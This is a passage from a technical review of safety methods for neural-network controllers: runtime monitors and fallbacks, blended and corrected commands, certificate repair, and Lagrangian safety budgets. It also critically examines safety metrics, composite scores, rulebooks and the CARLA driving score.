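Safety and performance scores both rose for three networks, and performance alone rose for two more. Xie and colleagues count all five as improvements in both. Only DNN1 and DNN2 in cruise control became safer but performed worse. These two networks learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

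The monitor made DNN1 much safer, but only about as safe as the fallback, a conventional cruise controller. Running alone, the fallback was safe 97.4% of the time and performed well 64.8% of the time. DNN1 with the monitor scored almost the same, at 97.5% and 63.6%. The monitor may have handed over control for most of the run, in which case an engineer could have replaced the network altogether. The benefit of switching is clearer for the SAC and TD3 networks, which were safer with the monitor than alone and still performed far better than the fallback.

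In fuel control, the fallback scored 71.8% on safety and 61.4% on performance, worse than either network, so switching to it could be expected to lower both scores. The combination of DNN2 and the fallback scored worse on both measures than either one alone. Xie and colleagues blame the weak fallback, but mismatched limits may also have contributed. They built the monitor to predict fuel deviations above 0.1, while the safety score counted every deviation above 0.02, so the monitor was not designed to predict most of the violations recorded.

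The experiment could reveal a full conflict between safety and performance only in cruise control, because the fuel and reactor models use nested limits on one signal. The conflict can be severe. Without the monitor, DNN1 was safe 51% of the time and performed well 91% of the time, so it must often have performed well while driving too close.

Even this result depends on how one reads the speed condition, which requires the car's speed minus the set speed to be at most 0.2. If the limit applies in both directions, the car has to stay within 0.2 of its set speed, but if it applies only to excess speed, the car can score 100% on performance by driving slowly or staying parked.

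Neither reading fits the scores well. In the standard MathWorks set-up, the car starts at 20 m/s and accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², so it needs 4.9 seconds to come within 0.2 m/s of a set speed of 30 m/s. A two-sided condition would therefore cap the score for a 50-second run at about 90%, but four of the reported scores are between 93% and 97%. With a one-sided condition, the conventional controller must have exceeded the set speed about a third of the time, which would be odd for MPC. The starting conditions may have differed from the standard ones. Under the one-sided reading, the fall in DNN1's performance would mean more time above the set speed, not slower driving.

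Readers also cannot compare these safety scores with the hard safety scores in Song and colleagues' benchmark, which count only runs that stay safe throughout. A car that is safe for 97.5% of a 50-second run is too close for 1.25 seconds. If those unsafe moments were spread evenly across runs, DNN1 with the monitor would break the requirement in every run and score zero on the benchmark.

### Blending instead of switching

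Sudden handovers cause a further problem when a network is still learning. While the fallback is in control, the plant's behaviour doesn't depend on what the network proposed, so the network learns little about how to avoid the next handover. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, therefore blend the two commands gradually:

u = (1 − λ) u_network + λ u_safe

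The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, scaled so that 1 is well inside the safe region and 0 is on its boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The network has full control when m is 1, and the fallback has full control when m is 0. A larger p keeps the fallback's share small until the system is closer to the boundary. Halfway to the boundary, that share is 27% if p is 2 and 0.7% if p is 10. The network learns p along with its other settings. Blending reduces the random variation that the network adds to its commands to explore, so exploration fades as the system approaches the boundary.

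Cao and colleagues compared this method, AutoSafe, with a version that switches abruptly to the same fallback and with SAC, the underlying learning algorithm, on its own. These are the average return and number of violations over five training runs:

| Task | SAC alone | Abrupt switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 478.6; 74.4 | 384.5; 0 | 477.7; 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −155.0; 24.4 | −124.0; 0 | −131.2; 0 |
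| Flying a quadrotor to a target | 0.6; 2,437.2 | 17.5; 50.0 | 740.8; 0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot | 601.5; 1,895.6 | 1,880.5; 0.2 | 2,015.2; 0 |

AutoSafe removed every violation, and on the cart it barely reduced return. On the two hardest tasks, SAC alone did badly on both safety and return. The fallback probably improved performance there because it came from a model of the plant, which gave the network knowledge it would otherwise have had to learn by trial and error.

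Blending's advantage over abrupt switching is less clear. Abrupt switching earned a higher return on the glucose task, and the four-legged robot's returns varied so much between training runs that the difference of 135 may be due to chance. The quadrotor provides the strongest evidence for blending. Return is also an imperfect measure of performance on the glucose task, because the reward deducts 1,000 points whenever glucose leaves the safe range.

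Another experiment varied how far the task's target was from the fallback's. The fallback always steered the cart towards the centre of its track, while the task was to hold it at the centre, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. With abrupt switching, the network at first needed fewer interventions as it learned, but for the two off-centre targets this progress stalled after about 20,000 steps. With blending, the network kept reducing the fallback's share, and it learned a higher p when the target was farther from the centre. How much a safety mechanism reduces performance therefore depends partly on how far the fallback's goal is from the task's.

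AutoSafe also trained safely on a real cart, with a small onboard computer issuing 50 commands a second. But like the monitor in Mosaic, it needs a trustworthy fallback, which engineers have to design from a model of the plant. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or overly cautious model can limit performance.

### Correcting individual commands

A conventional fallback may not exist for tasks such as catching a ball with a robot arm. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts the network's own command when it looks unsafe. A second network is trained to predict a run's robustness from the current state and command. If the prediction is negative, the method changes the command in up to three small steps that raise the predicted robustness. It does not maximize that value, because an extremely safe command might perform the task poorly.

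Wang and colleagues added random noise to the commands to give the predictor enough failures to learn from, and recorded 5,000 runs for each task and controller. They tested the method without this noise on five simulated robot-arm tasks, each with one network trained with PPO and one trained with TRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. For inserting a peg into a hole, the success rate rose from 82% to 86% with PPO and from 92% to 98% with TRPO. Under a stricter tolerance, stacking cubes with PPO improved from 86% to 92%, and balancing a ball on a tray improved from 21% to 29%.

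Most of the other changes were smaller, and the paper reports one result inconsistently. For balancing a ball with TRPO, one table shows the method lowering the success rate from 100% to 93%, while another shows a 100% success rate with the same method.

These results cannot show a conflict between safety and performance, because Wang and colleagues define safety as completing the task. Missing the hole with a peg is a performance failure that need not endanger anyone, and the tests include no separate safety limit, such as one on the arm's force. The corrections add 1.3 milliseconds of computing time to an average step of 7.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a controller that issues 60 commands a second.

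Their comparison with an older method, Safe Exploration, shows that corrections can make a network much worse at its task. Safe Exploration predicts the effect of a command with a linear model, which suits these complicated movements poorly. It reduced the PPO network's success at catching a ball from 100% to 70%, and the TRPO network's success at reaching a point under the strict tolerance from 71% to 21%.

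### Retraining on corrected runs

Engineers can retrain the network on corrected runs instead of correcting its commands during operation. In *AUTOREPAIR*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023) record 10,000 simulated runs and pick out the unsafe ones. For each unsafe run, a search algorithm looks for the smallest change to part of the command signal that makes the run safe. If a car braked too late, for instance, the corrected signal might make it brake slightly earlier. The researchers then add the corrected runs to the training data.

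The search usually finds several acceptable corrections, and Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one: the correction that only just meets the requirement, the one closest to the original commands, or a random one. They retrained six networks, two for each of three models, and tested them on 1,000 new runs. The table gives the percentage of safe runs:

| Network | Before | Just safe | Closest | Random |
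|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

Every network improved with at least one way of choosing corrections, but no single way improved more than four of the six, and retraining made the network less safe in six of the 18 cases. In the worst case, the first cruise control network's failure rate rose from 2.6% to 24% of runs. Every corrected run in the training data was safe, but a network trained on them can still behave differently in situations it used to handle well. Lyu and colleagues recommend adjusting the training settings or trying another way of choosing corrections. An engineer would then need fresh test runs to confirm the best result, since picking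 the best of several tends to overstate performance.

They also examined performance after retraining with the "just safe" corrections, their default. For cruise control, they measured distance travelled, speed error while safe, speed of recovery, comfort, and the share of time for which the car met the safety requirement. The last of these is a safety measure, so an improvement in it doesn't show that the car does its job better. They conclude that retraining reduces performance only slightly. For example, the second cruise control network became much safer and covered almost the same distance, although the second fuel network became less accurate.

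Retraining adds no delay during operation, but preparing the data takes a lot of computing time. Correcting one unsafe run of the second cruise control network took an average of nine minutes, and correcting all 1,800 took the equivalent of nearly 12 days of computing.

### Repairing a controller for a new obstacle

Most of these experiments kept the safety requirement fixed, although Cao and colleagues also ran tests in which AutoSafe adapted to changing obstacles. In a mine or a warehouse, a new obstacle can make a previously safe route dangerous. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for controllers that already have a mathematical proof of safety.

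The proof relies on a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state. B is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. A third condition requires that

B(next state) ≤ λ B(present state)

for some λ between 0 and 1, in every state outside the unsafe region. If B is zero or negative now, it must therefore be zero or negative at the next step too, so the system can never enter an unsafe state. A new obstacle invalidates the proof because B may not be positive there.

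Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and leave the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first try adjusting only the last layer of the network that represents B. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box. A final check makes sure the system can't become unsafe when it crosses the edge of the box.

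Researchers tested the local repair method on four small control problems, including a pendulum, adding five obstacles to each. It restored the proof every time. Retraining the entire controller and certificate succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the problems and exceeded the two-hour limit in all other cases. In the three cases where retraining succeeded, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, ranging from about 3.5 to 26 times faster.

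After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a detour around an obstacle takes time or energy. The percentage is hard to interpret as a loss of performance, because the reward includes a penalty of 50 for each collision and so mixes safety with performance. A percentage change also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If a reward falls from 100 to 84, the loss is 16%, but adding 100 points to every run would reduce it to 8% without changing the system's behaviour.

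The comparison with shielding, which checks and corrects commands throughout operation, is more informative because both methods faced the same obstacles and used the same reward. On one problem with three new obstacles, Lv and colleagues ran each method 200 times. The repaired controller succeeded in every run, with an average reward of 54.6, while the shielded one succeeded in 97% of runs, with an average of 51.3. The shield intervened 1,354 times, and its checks and corrections took 573 seconds in total, compared with 96 seconds for the three repairs. Lv and colleagues still consider shielding better suited to obstacles that soon disappear, since a repair is worthwhile only if the system meets the same obstacle repeatedly.

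## What does reinforcement learning with a safety budget measure?

Reinforcement learning research often allows a controller to behave unsafely as long as its average cost per run stays within a safety budget. Researchers compare controllers by their return and by whether they keep to the budget. A controller that meets the budget can still break its safety requirement in many runs.

### The constrained problem

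Let J_R be a controller's average return per run, J_C its average cost and d the budget. Training looks for the controller π that solves

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A constrained Markov decision process is a task with a separate cost and budget. In an example from Eckel and colleagues, a heating system minimises energy use while keeping discomfort below a limit.

A simpler approach subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The controller learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A budget states the desired level directly. Ray et al. also expect a cost function to carry over between tasks more easily than a reward, since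 "do not hit a person" applies whatever a robot is building.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how much searching it takes to choose a fixed penalty. For each task, it tested eight penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 per unit of cost and set an upper limit at the largest one that kept more than 75% of the return earned with no penalty. On one task, CarGoal, even the smallest penalty lowered return too far to meet this criterion.

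### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian methods search for the penalty automatically. The penalty per unit of cost is a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and the controller trains to maximise

J_R − λ (J_C − d)

After each batch of runs, the algorithm compares the average cost with the budget and updates the multiplier, where η is a small step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

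Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at zero:

| Batch | Average cost | Cost minus budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | +50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 0.6 |

The controller ignores safety in the first batch. In later batches, each unit of cost takes first 0.5 and then 0.7 points off its reward. Once the cost drops below the budget, the penalty shrinks and the controller can take more risk. The method therefore steers cost towards the budget rather than towards zero. Two additional networks usually help with training. One predicts future reward and the other future cost, so the controller can learn which commands lead to each (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

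The multiplier tends to react too late. It grows for as long as cost exceeds the budget, even if cost is already falling quickly, so it peaks just as cost gets back to the budget. Cost then falls too far, the multiplier shrinks, and cost rises again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) identified this as a known problem in control systems. The update sums past errors, as the integral term of a PID controller does, and an integral term on its own often oscillates. Adding the proportional and derivative terms damped the oscillations.

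Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers methods that limit the expected future cost in every state, rather than the average over the whole run. These methods need a network to set a different multiplier for each state, which makes the oscillations worse.

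### The budget of 25

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave the field a common set of tests. Simulated robots move to goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and each task has one function for reward and others for cost. Ray and colleagues, who built it, recommended reporting three scores:

- the return of the finished controller
- the cost of the finished controller
- the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps

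They also tested algorithms that ignore cost, to make sure that doing the task well did not automatically keep the robot safe.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the tests on newer software and added robots, speed limits and tasks for several robots at once. It compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation to graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. It has eight tasks with three levels of difficulty each.

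The usual budget is 25 per run. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) traces the figure to the original Safety Gym work, and Tomilin and colleagues apply it to all their tasks, although the runs differ in length. If every unsafe step costs 1, the budget allows very different shares of unsafe time:

| Steps per run | CRAX tasks | Unsafe share allowed |
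|---|---|---|
| 200 | Reach | 12.5% |
| 500 | Lift | 5% |
| 1,000 | Goal, Circle, Height | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | Push, Pathway, Velocity | 1.25% |

An unsafe step does not always have a cost of 1. In the Height task, a humanoid robot has to stay below an imaginary ceiling, and the cost of a step grows with how far the robot rises above it. A total cost of 25 could therefore come from many small excesses or a few large ones. In the Reach task, if a robot arm overlaps two hazards, the costs of both are added.

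How much unsafe time a budget allows also depends on how long each step lasts. In a Safety-Gymnasium racing task with 25 steps per second, a run takes 40 seconds and each step in contact with a barrier uses 1 unit of the budget, so the budget allows an average of one second of contact per run. In the cruise control model, which has ten steps per second, the same budget would let the car follow too closely for 2.5 seconds per run.

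Some tasks are easy enough that the safety budget makes no difference. At the lowest difficulty, PPO with no safety constraint already had average costs within the budget, at 20.2 in Height and 15.0 in Pathway. Comparing constrained methods on these two tasks at that difficulty therefore measures only performance.

### Do controllers stay within the budget?

Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times on all 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and counted it as safe if its average cost was below 25. They also counted how often each method had the highest return among the safe ones. These are the results for plain PPO and four of the constrained methods:

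| Method | Safe | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lag) | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 79% | 1 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 of 24 |

FOCOPS limits how far each update can change the controller, and P3O increases a penalty when the controller exceeds the budget. PPO-Lag stayed within the budget most often but rarely had the best return.

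Some of these verdicts are close to arbitrary because the methods steer their cost towards the budget. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and counted as unsafe, while PPO-Lag earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9 and counted as safe. The uncertainty in these averages is around 5%, or more than one unit of cost, so chance could easily have reversed the verdicts.

A controller can also meet the budget by failing at its task. In the hardest Lift task, a six-legged robot must walk with four feet off the ground. PPO-Lag scored a return of 0.0 on this task at a cost of 1.4, and that result counts towards its 96%.

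Even when two methods have the same safety cost, a difference in return may reflect general training settings rather than how the methods handle safety. On the easiest Push task, PPO-Lag, its PID version and P3O had returns between 25 and 34. Limiting each PPO update to a smaller change in the controller raised all three returns to about 81 while costs stayed near 25, so the original controllers had been far below the trade-off frontier.

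Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lag with budgets of 15 and 35. Its cost adapted to the new budget in every task, but return fell much more when the budget dropped by 10 than it rose when the budget increased by 10. In these tasks, each further reduction in cost therefore meant a larger loss of return.

Tomilin and colleagues score safety over the whole of training. They average the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, then divide by the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, and one controller always has a cost of 25 per run, while another has a cost of 50 for the first half of training and zero after that. Their cost rates are equal, but the first controller scores zero and the second scores 0.5. In the easiest Velocity task, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget, although its final cost was only 19.3.

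On harder driving tasks, a multiplier may not bring cost down to the budget at all. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, used the racing task with eight concrete barricades. They point out that the multiplier rises only after collisions have pushed cost over the budget. Their method adds an earlier warning from CLIP, a model that compares images with text, which scores each camera frame for how closely it matches descriptions of good driving and of danger. The first score adds a bonus to the reward and the second can raise the multiplier. They added the parts one at a time:

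| Method | Return | Cost | Trained controllers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 0.7 | 55.8 | 2 of 3 |
| With reward bonus | 63.8 | 40.7 | 3 of 3 |
| With danger score in the multiplier | 63.8 | 40.2 | 2 of 3 |
| With less weight on unclear images | 31.8 | 22.5 | 1 of 5 |

Only the last version met the budget on average, and one of its five controllers exceeded it. The returns are hard to interpret as driving performance. The bonus adds a tenth of a score between 0 and 1 at each of 1,000 steps, so it could contribute up to 100 points. PPO without the bonus earned only 1.3. If the reported return includes the bonus, as its size suggests, most of the 63.8 points come from CLIP's scores for the images. Giving unclear images less weight also shrinks the bonus, so the last version's lower return doesn't necessarily mean that the car drove worse.

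*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports better results and addresses a different fault in the multiplier. If an algorithm always picks the multiplier value that maximises the penalty term, the multiplier jumps between zero and the highest value allowed. The paper's smoother update met the average budget in all six settings tested. In several settings of HASARD, a benchmark based on a first-person game, its controllers earned more reward than the human baseline with a lower safety cost.

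### What an average leaves out

Two controllers can have the same average number of unsafe steps per run but behave very differently. In a hypothetical test, each completes 100 runs of 1,000 steps and averages 20 unsafe steps per run. One has 20 isolated unsafe steps in every run. The other has none in 98 runs and is unsafe at every step of the remaining two.

| Score | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
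| Average cost | 20 | 20 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 20 | 400 |
| Longest unsafe stretch | 1 step | 1,000 steps |
| Runs with no violation | 0% | 98% |

Both controllers meet a budget of 25. The steady controller does better on the second and third scores, and the erratic one does better on the last. If a single unsafe step can destroy the machine, the erratic controller is better because it puts the machine at risk in two runs instead of 100. The steady one is better if damage builds up during a long violation.

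The second score is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of runs, those with the highest cost. The third is close to expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which Eckel and colleagues applied to the hopping robot. EMCC is based on the longest unsafe stretch in each run, as a share of the run. For each third of training, they take the worst run in each batch and average the worst tenth of these values. Because EMCC counts only the longest violation in each run, it cannot replace total cost.

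Eckel and colleagues reported all these measures for SafetyPointCircle1, in which a simulated robot earns reward by circling and incurs cost when it leaves the permitted area. The budget was 25. The table compares TRPO and SAC, each with a Lagrange multiplier, with CPO, which tries to keep every update within the budget. The figures are averages over three trained controllers, each with ten test runs after training:

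| Score | CPO | TRPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 35.52 | 19.78 | 57.54 |
| Cost | 13.23 | 74.73 | 182.4 |
| Average cost of the worst half of runs | 24.47 | 140.13 | 202.33 |
| Cost rate during training | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| EMCC, last third of training | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

CPO is the only one of the three that meets the budget, and it dominates TRPO-Lag because it is better on every row. SAC-Lag earns 62% more return than CPO at almost 14 times the cost, so neither dominates the other, but the budget rules out SAC-Lag regardless of its return.

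Judging by the worst-half figures, the algorithms fail in different ways. If the worst half of TRPO-Lag's runs had an average cost of 140 and all its runs averaged 75, the better half must have averaged only about 9. A typical run was so either much safer or much less safe than the overall average suggests. SAC-Lag's better half still averaged about 162, more than six times the budget. CPO's worst half used nearly the whole budget, while its better half averaged about 2.

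SAC-Lag has the lowest EMCC in the last third of training despite having the highest cost rate, which suggests many shorter violations. However, batch size affects this comparison, as it did with the hopping robot. SAC-Lag collected one run per batch and the other two collected 20, which favours SAC-Lag.

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on this task and two others with the same budget. Only three of the 15 pairings of algorithm and task met the budget: CPO on this task, and both CPO and TRPO-Lag on the hopping robot. WCSAC, one of the five, is designed to limit the average cost of the worst half of runs instead of the overall average. On SafetyPointCircle1, the worst half of its runs still had an average cost of 139.60, and its return was only 1.26. CPO's good result doesn't settle which method is best, because Ray and colleagues had found that it performed poorly on Safety Gym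 compared with Lagrangian methods.

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) try to prevent rare, very unsafe runs by changing how the controller learns. Before each update, their method calculates a slightly altered controller that should perform worse and uses it to choose the update's direction. In a simplified mathematical case, they show that this gives rare unsafe actions more influence on learning and rare safe actions less. They added the method to several existing algorithms and trained each version five times. It improved safety, return or both on two Safety Gym tasks with a safety budget of 10 and on two walking tasks where each fall counts as a violation.

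The method also reduced the highest costs, but the evidence is stronger for the four-legged Ant robot than for the two-legged Walker2d. For Ant, Mani and colleagues report a lower 95th percentile, the level that only the worst 5% of runs exceed. For Walker2d, they report the 80th percentile instead because the 95th stayed near one fall per run, which means that at least about one run in 20 still ended in a fall.

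Another way to look beyond the average is to count the runs that go badly wrong. Tetteh and Fleming report the share of test runs whose cost is more than four times the budget. In a driving simulator with moderate traffic, their method reduced this share from 41% to 26%.

### A budget of zero

A positive budget makes sense for battery use or wear, but Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no catastrophic failure is acceptable. They set the budget to zero and report two scores. Safety probability is the share of runs with no violation. Safe reward is the average return over all runs, counting any run with a violation as zero.

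Lagrange multipliers work poorly with a budget of zero. Cost can't be negative, so J_C − 0 is never below zero and the multiplier can only stay the same or rise. If it starts too low, the controller may remain unsafe for much of training, and if it gets too high, it can't come back down. CPO also has trouble with this budget, because whenever it can't find an update that satisfies the budget, it reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

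SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction, usually 75%, of the largest cost reduction available at that step, which leaves room to improve reward as well. Wagner and colleagues proved that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost, and the highest reward available at that cost, in problems with finitely many states and actions. They then compared the practical version with ten existing methods on seven difficult Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each method five times. Each cell gives safe reward, then safety probability:

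| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5; 99% | 0.96; 99% | 11; 81% |
| Point Goal | 1.6; 68% | −1.3; 86% | 0.09; 79% |
| Car Push | 0.38; 71% | −1.3; 93% | −0.19; 89% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860; 100% | 880; 100% | 72; 60% |

On Point Goal and Car Push, CPO had fewer unsafe runs than SB-TRPO but did not learn either task. SB-TRPO earned a positive safe reward on all seven tasks but had violations in about a third of its runs on the two Goal tasks.

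The Point Goal result shows how lenient the usual budget is. SB-TRPO's average cost there was 18, which would meet a budget of 25, yet 32% of its runs contained a violation. The average cost of those runs must have been about 56.

Safe reward replaces an unsafe run's return with zero, which raises the score when that return is negative. On Point Goal, for example, CPO's ordinary return was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3. Safety probability doesn't have this problem, but it treats a run with one unsafe step the same as a run with a thousand.

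Wagner and colleagues also trained the existing methods with a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the controllers used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly declined. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks even with a budget of zero, so Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the machine is in use.

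## Can a single number combine safety and performance?

A safety budget scores safety and performance separately and sets a limit on the safety score. Many benchmarks instead merge the two into a composite score, a single number used to rank every controller. Any such formula implies an exchange rate, the amount of performance that makes up for a given loss of safety, even if its designers never worked that rate out. The choice of formula can change which behavior scores best. Under one version of the score on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, many learned controllers scored best by driving about a tenth of the route and then parking.

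### Rules for combining two scores

Three hypothetical cruise controllers show how the main rules for combining safety and performance differ. Safety is the share of time with a sufficient gap, and performance is the share of time at the set speed. No controller dominates another, so all three are on the trade-off frontier.

| | Cautious | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100% | 74% | 50% |
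| Performance | 50% | 74% | 100% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 75 | 74 | 75 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gate at 70% safety | 50 | 74 | 0 |
| Strict priority to safety | first | second | third |

A weighted sum gives safety a weight w between 0 and 1 and performance a weight of 1 − w. Cautious then scores 50 + 50w, Bold scores 100 − 50w, and Middle scores 74 whatever the weight. Middle beats Cautious only if w is below 0.48, and it beats Bold only if w is above 0.52. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum cannot select Middle. An engineer who gradually raised w would see the choice switch from Bold to Cautious at w = 0.5 and might conclude that no intermediate option existed.

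On a graph of the two scores, Middle lies just inside the straight line that joins Cautious and Bold. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point inside such a line, so no choice of weights would select Middle. This is partly reasonable, because tossing a coin before each run to choose between Cautious and Bold would average 75% on both scores, slightly better than Middle. But half of those runs would use Bold, which is unsafe half of the time, and an engineer may be unwilling to accept that. The Lagrange multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning are also weights of this kind.

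Multiplying the safety and performance scores favours balance, so the product is highest for Middle. It is zero for a parked car, which has no performance. Rescaling either score by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so a product avoids the problem of mixed units that affects sums. However, the ranking still depends on where each scale has its zero.

A gate gives a controller its performance score if it meets a safety threshold and zero otherwise. Safety beyond the threshold does not raise the score. With the threshold at 70%, Middle wins, but a controller that is safe 69.9% of the time gets the same score as one that is never safe. Raising the threshold to 100% makes Cautious the winner.

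Strict priority ranks systems by safety first and uses performance only to break ties. Ties are rare when scores are continuous, so performance may hardly ever affect the ranking. A car that is safe 99.9% of the time and always at its set speed would rank below a parked car that is safe 100% of the time.

Researchers can also report the whole frontier and leave the choice to the reader. To compare training methods that each produce many controllers, they often calculate the area a frontier covers, known as the hypervolume. Each controller covers the rectangle between its point on the graph and the origin. Together the three controllers cover 81% of the square, and removing Middle reduces this to 75%, so Middle does contribute to the score. The area still depends on where the rectangles begin, a judgement that isn't visible in the final number. If they start at 50% on both scales, Middle is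 the only controller that covers any area.

### Rulebooks

Strict priority becomes more practical when engineers define each violation carefully and leave some priorities open. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they developed for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. A rule r gives every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies fully and grows with the violation. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, in which some pairs of rules may have no order. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

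for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-priority rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

An outcome can therefore be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one.

Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what the car should do when it has to break a rule. A speed-limit rule that only records whether the car exceeded 45 km/h gives the car no reason to slow down once it has done so. They suggest measuring the time above the limit, or that time multiplied by the car's largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid an impact.

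In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car can respond to an obstacle in four ways. Path a is blocked. Path b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Paths c and d keep clear of it by leaving the lane, and d is longer than c. Avoiding the blockage has the highest priority and keeping the path short has the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle fall in between, with neither ranked above the other. Under this rulebook, a ranks last and c ranks above d, but b and c are not ranked against each other. Path b becomes the best option if the engineers then rank lane keeping above clearance, and c does if they rank clearance higher. Censi and colleagues write that, ideally, national regulations based on public debate would set the priorities between conflicting rules, and developers would settle the rest.

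In another example, the order of priorities determines what a car hits. The car can't stop in time for an obstacle, and swerving would cause a collision with an oncoming car. If avoiding collisions for which it is at fault takes priority over avoiding all others, the car hits the obstacle. Under the same ordering, it would choose a severe crash that was someone else's fault over a slight one that was its own.

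*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a weighted sum as a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank, and strict priority as one in which every rule has its own rank. Under the definition above, though, equal rank alone leads only to domination. A weighted sum also requires merging the rules, which Censi and colleagues allow, but someone must choose the weights.

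The right priorities may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts its rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, precautionary measures and progress. It treats any fixed order of these groups as only a starting point. An algorithm then swaps priorities between groups to better match people's judgements of example drives.

A benchmark that ranks rules by priority loses much of the benefit if it averages over all of them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) compared a planner with human drivers in 150 scenarios, using 25 rules. On the plain average, the planner lost 44 scenarios and won 32. Some rules depended on the recorded human drive, which put the planner at a disadvantage. Without those rules, it lost 30 scenarios and won 34. Giving important rules more weight only halved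 the average gap, from 1.04 to 0.52 percentage points. Most of the original gap came from two low-priority rules.

### Why stopping early won on CARLA

The driving score on CARLA's public leaderboard for self-driving software is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty, which starts at 1. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. A car that completed the route but hit two pedestrians would score 100 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 25.

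Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that this formula made it worthwhile to stop early. Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate, so that its penalty shrinks by a factor I with every kilometre. After a fraction x of a route of length L km, its expected score is about

S(x) = 100 · x · I^(Lx)

Completion grows in proportion to distance, but the penalty shrinks exponentially. The derivative is

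S′(x) = 100 · I^(Lx) · (1 + L x ln I)

which is zero at x = −1/(L ln I). For L = 10.295 and I = 0.43, the peak is at x = 0.115, after about 1.2 km. The formula gives a score of 4.2 there and 0.02 for the complete route.

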